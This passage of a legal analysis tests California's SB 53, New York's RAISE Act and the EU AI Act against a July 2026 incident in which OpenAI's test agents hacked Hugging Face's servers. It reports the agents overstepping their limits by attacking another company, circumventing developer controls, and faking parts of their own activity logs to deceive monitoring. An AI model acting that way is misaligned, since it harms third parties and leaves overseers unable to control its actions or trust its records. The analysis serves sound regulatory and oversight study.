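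Colorado adopted final rules around November 20. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from adoption to ask for an injunction, which would put the deadline at about December 18, and cautions that xAI may not file. The order doesn't provide for that. The court had not ruled on vagueness by mid-November, so the case gives no guidance on whether "reasonable care" is clear enough for an AI statute. If xAI continues, it will have to amend its complaint, and its vagueness claim will probably be weaker against the new act than against the old one.

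### Challenges to the frontier AI laws

As of early December 2026, no developer seems to have brought a vagueness challenge to SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois act, though a recent filing could have gone unnoticed. Companies have less reason to sue over these laws than over Colorado's first AI law, because the provision most open to challenge, New York's ban on deployment, was removed before it took effect, and the large developers already publish documents much like those the laws require.

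The prominent lawsuits have instead been against developers. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on November 16 over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, claiming public nuisance and "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. Those terms are at least as open-ended as "catastrophic risk", but courts have been interpreting them for generations. A developer that persuaded a court to strike down SB 53's definition would still be subject to laws that use terms like these.

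SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so a developer that asked a court to suspend it now would also face the objection that it had waited too long. When xAI sued Minnesota in July 2026 over a ban on software that generates fake nude images, it argued only from the First Amendment. The judge refused to suspend the law and did not discuss whether that argument was good. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives the main reason as xAI's delay of about three months after the law passed. New York's amended act is easier to challenge because it is not yet in force, but the state's new office can define its terms.

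A company could still raise vagueness later, as a defence, if the attorney general sued it for a penalty. The judge would then have an actual statement or incident report to consider, and would need to decide only whether this company could have known that the statute covered its conduct.

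## Applying the definitions to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The attack injured nobody, but lawmakers had named AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among their reasons for passing SB 53, so it is a good test of the law's wording. Below, an answer is "settled" if the text leaves no serious dispute on the known facts. It is "arguable" if the text better supports one answer but a competent lawyer could defend the other, and "open" if neither the text nor any ruling supports one answer over the other.

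### The legally relevant facts

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company internally tested several models' hacking ability with weaker safeguards than its public products have. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the damage, but agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on July 9, also took part. From July 11 the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Sol agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. No published figure for the losses is known.

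The agents were looking for answers to their test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI wrote that the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". It asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to Mission Local's summary of their report, about 700 agents joined the attack, and agents faked parts of their own activity logs. The investigators agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or how well it responded, so OpenAI itself is the source of much of the public evidence about human supervision.

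Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on July 19, staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and the company announced its involvement on July 21. An OpenAI team had noticed agents with forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant that finding was.

### The listed events and the size of the harm

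SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that public data do not confirm whether the research model passed that threshold. It may well have, since OpenAI calls it comparable in scale to Sol. OpenAI could settle the question by counting the operations used in training.

If the models qualify, the attack included a listed event. Breaking into another company's servers is a cyberattack in the ordinary sense. Whether it happened with "no meaningful human oversight" is arguable, because OpenAI's staff set up the evaluation and could stop it. But a company that proved it had supervised the agents closely would be admitting that it supervised an attack on another company. A lawyer can avoid this question, because evading the developer's control is a separate listed event with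 no oversight condition, and OpenAI's own account that the models "circumvented controls" is enough to establish it.

The attack also falls short of SB 53's harm threshold, because no report suggests more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, but SB 53 does not allow separate incidents to be added together.

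### Whether the attack revealed a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of future harm, so the small losses in July do not settle whether one exists. The definition covers a developer's "use" of a model as well as its release, so a model can pose such a risk even if the company never releases it. Another such attack would also be hard to call unforeseeable now that one has happened.

It is unclear whether the risk is "material." In its complaint against OpenAI, the state argues that a future loss of control could endanger anything that relies on a computer or an internet connection. But these agents were trying to get test answers, and a billion-dollar loss would require a different goal or a serious accident.

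The record of earlier incidents can't decide the matter either. Suppose, unrealistically, that all 80 incidents were independent and equally dangerous. If each had a 4 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe, the chance of getting through all 80 without one would be only about 4 percent (0.96^80), so the true chance per incident is probably below 4 percent. But if each had a 1-in-1,000 chance, 80 incidents without a catastrophe would be likely, and at 80 incidents a year, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would still be about 1 in 13. A company could therefore have a long record of harmless incidents and a risk that most people would call material.

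Developers send the state summaries of their internal-use assessments, but the summaries are confidential, so the public can't easily find out whether OpenAI has assessed this risk. LawAI points out that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing the risk less thoroughly.

### Whether it was a critical safety incident

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The definition of that term has four branches in the text that AGORA reproduces.

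| Critical safety incident | The July attack | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or change or theft of, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury | No injury | Settled: no |
| Harm from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk | Harm far below the threshold | Settled: no |
| Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | No injury | Settled: no |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, under certain conditions | Possibly | Open |

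The first legal analysis, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), stated in July that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The later finding that logs were faked is partial evidence that they had. The statute refers to "deceptive techniques", and a forged log misleads its reader even if, as a defender might argue, the model had no intention to deceive. A stronger objection is that the deception must be "against the frontier developer", so it matters whether OpenAI's staff or somebody else would have relied on the false entries. The deception element is arguable, but the case for it is fairly strong.

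The deception must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED took this to exclude the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, because OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking skill in a controlled setting, not an unplanned attack on a real company. Their reading fits the words better, since the exception covers only the behavior that the evaluation was designed to elicit. It also fits the likely purpose, which is to avoid burdening a company with paperwork each time it successfully tests whether a model will deceive it. The point is arguable, but the exception probably does not apply.

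Finally, the model must act "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet. They write that autonomous hacking ability raises the possible harm, but so do most improvements in AI, and that an attack with limited losses falls far short of mass casualties. OpenAI's own description of the attack as a "warning shot" supports the argument that the condition was met.

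The legislature also didn't say whether the risk must increase compared with what the company believed the week before or with what it would be if the model did not exist. The increase must be in a catastrophic risk, which has to be material already. If the faked logs showed that the chance of disaster was one in a million rather than one in 10 million, the risk would be ten times higher than anyone thought but might still be too small to count. The words "in a manner" seem to apply to the deception, so the hacking alone may not be enough. The state would have to argue that a model that hides its activity is harder to stop and could therefore do much more damage before anyone noticed. That argument is reasonable, and OpenAI took nine days to connect the intrusion to its own agents, but it is unclear how much the deception raises the risk.

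A reportable incident must meet every condition, so moderate doubts about several of them can make a duty to report unlikely. If the three questions were independent, a lawyer who was 80 percent sure about the deception, 80 percent sure that the exception did not apply and 40 percent sure about the increased risk would put the chance of a duty to report at about one in four.

The deadline is also uncertain. If discovery means learning that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the 15 days ended on August 4. If it means learning of the faked logs, they ended by September 10 at the latest, because OpenAI and the investigators published their reports on August 26. What the team saw in May was probably not yet a critical safety incident, so it would not have started the 15-day period.

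### The EU's "serious incident"

The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI concludes that only the criterion of harm to property could plausibly apply, because Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law and there is no public evidence of a sufficiently serious breach of rights.

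On the narrow reading of the EU definition, "property" means physical objects, and the attack damaged none, so OpenAI had no duty to report it. Lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems, meaning products built for particular uses, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. California counts intangible property but requires a loss of more than $1 billion. A theft of data worth $300 million would fall below California's threshold and, on the narrow reading, would not be harm to property in the EU.

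The purposive reading starts from the purpose of the reports, which is to tell regulators about dangers that only the companies can see. The EU's Court of Justice considers a provision's aims and context as well as its wording. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models say that serious incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", such as cyberattacks and a model's "(self-)exfiltration". Self-exfiltration is when a model copies its own weights out of a secure place. LawAI argues that the word "self" shows that the model can also be the attacker, though it admits that the passage might seem to cover only attacks on a model. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, also requires a report if a model's involvement directly or indirectly leads to a serious cybersecurity breach.

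Neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court. The purposive reading still seems better, especially for a company that has signed the code, though a company facing a fine could fairly object that the Act does not mention cyberattacks. It is therefore arguable whether the attack was reportable. It is also unsettled how bad a breach must be to count as "serious". LawAI's indicators include the number of agents, the controls they got around and whether any faked their transcripts. These measure how alarming the models' behaviour was rather than the harm it did, which is what California's figures measure.

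The Act's scope is a separate difficulty, because the Act essentially covers models on the EU market and OpenAI never intended to sell the research model. But Sol had been public for two days when the intrusion into Hugging Face began, and a model's indirect involvement is enough to bring an event within the Act. LawAI argues that OpenAI's report then had to cover the research model too. An attack by unreleased models alone might fall outside the reporting duty.

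### A ban on unreasonable risk

Neither New York's removed ban nor SB 1047's would have stopped the evaluation, because neither covered a developer's own testing. That settles the question for the research model if OpenAI's account is right. However, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, in which the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announces a 15-state demand for information, says OpenAI "released" an experimental model. Under a ban on release, the state would have to prove that OpenAI released the model.

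A court would have had to decide whether releasing Sol on July 9 created an unreasonable risk of at least 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and a court could judge the company by what it should have known. But the public version of Sol had safeguards that the tested agents lacked, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. The question remains open because nobody knows how likely the public version was to cause a catastrophe.

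The same statement about guardrails could hurt OpenAI in an ordinary negligence case. The company had reason to let its models attempt attacks while testing their hacking skill, but it could presumably have set up alerts for staff without blocking anything. If alerts would have cost little, failing to set them up would be negligent under Learned Hand's formula, even though the expected harm was modest. A court could find OpenAI negligent on that basis without deciding that anyone faced an unreasonable risk of mass casualties.

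Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right that more of that bill would have applied than of SB 53. SB 1047 required developers to report, within 72 hours, incidents that "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm. These included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, even without deception. The developer would still have had to decide whether the attack increased the risk of a catastrophe, which is also the hardest question to answer under SB 53.

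### What officials and OpenAI have said

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke 16 days before the investigators published their finding about the faked logs. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The office is not known to have reconsidered the question in light of the logs. Its opinion does not bind a court or the attorney general.

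KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. OpenAI also reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI, but did not report a May episode in which its agents flooded a software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

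As far as is known, the Commission has neither said whether the law required OpenAI's report nor opened a case. It could not enforce the duty until August 2, after the attack.

California Attorney General Bonta issued a subpoena in September, and Governor Newsom signed an executive order, N-9-26, telling state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including an updated definition of a critical safety incident. Bonta's November lawsuit relies on older public nuisance and unfair competition laws, and press accounts of the complaint mention no claim that OpenAI broke SB 53's reporting rule. He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking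 incident* (2026) reports that he also seeks $2,500 per violation.

The suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing. If the attorney general relied on SB 53's ban on misleading statements, he might have to show that the statements concerned a "material" risk. Under the older laws, he can avoid that question. He still relies on evaluative words, calling the danger an "already unacceptable risk", and the complaint describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

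Bonta's office also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information and heavily edited documents. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it will keep working with the attorney general's office. No court is known to have ruled on the claims as of early December.

### Where the definitions strain

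California's definition works badly for warnings. Three of its four branches require injury or enormous losses, which the state would usually learn about from the news. Only the deception branch could cover an event with little harm, but the developer first has to know how much the event raised the risk. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to produce that information, so the law should not require anyone to have it before reporting.

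LawAI proposes requiring developers to report certain events whether or not they cause harm, including when a model carries out an autonomous cyberattack or circumvents its developer's controls. A developer can usually tell whether its model attacked another company's server without estimating the odds of a catastrophe. The July attack would clearly have been reportable if the rule also covered models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as LawAI recommends.

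The difficulty is the number of incidents. LawAI cites an Axios report that companies and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by frontier models. If 30,000 of them were reportable and an official spent 20 minutes on each, the work would take 10,000 hours, or about a year for five full-time staff. That may be manageable, but a legislature that wanted fewer reports would have to add a word such as "serious", and somebody would have to decide what it meant. Arnold and Llerena suggest that more burdensome reporting duties should cover fewer events, so that many events require a short notice and only the worst require a detailed report.

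The EU could address the narrow meaning of "property" more easily, because the Commission can amend its guidelines to confirm that a serious breach includes an attack by a model. A court could still disagree, and the guidelines would have to cover near misses separately. If Hugging Face had stopped the agents within a minute, there might have been no serious breach, even though the agents' behaviour would have been just as worrying.

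Extending a ban on unreasonable risk to internal testing could also prevent companies from running the tests that reveal a danger. The AI Act requires adversarial testing because companies need to find out what a model can do before they release it. A legislature could instead require specific safeguards during testing, such as alerts to staff when an agent contacts an outside system, and apply the word "unreasonable" only to the decision to release.
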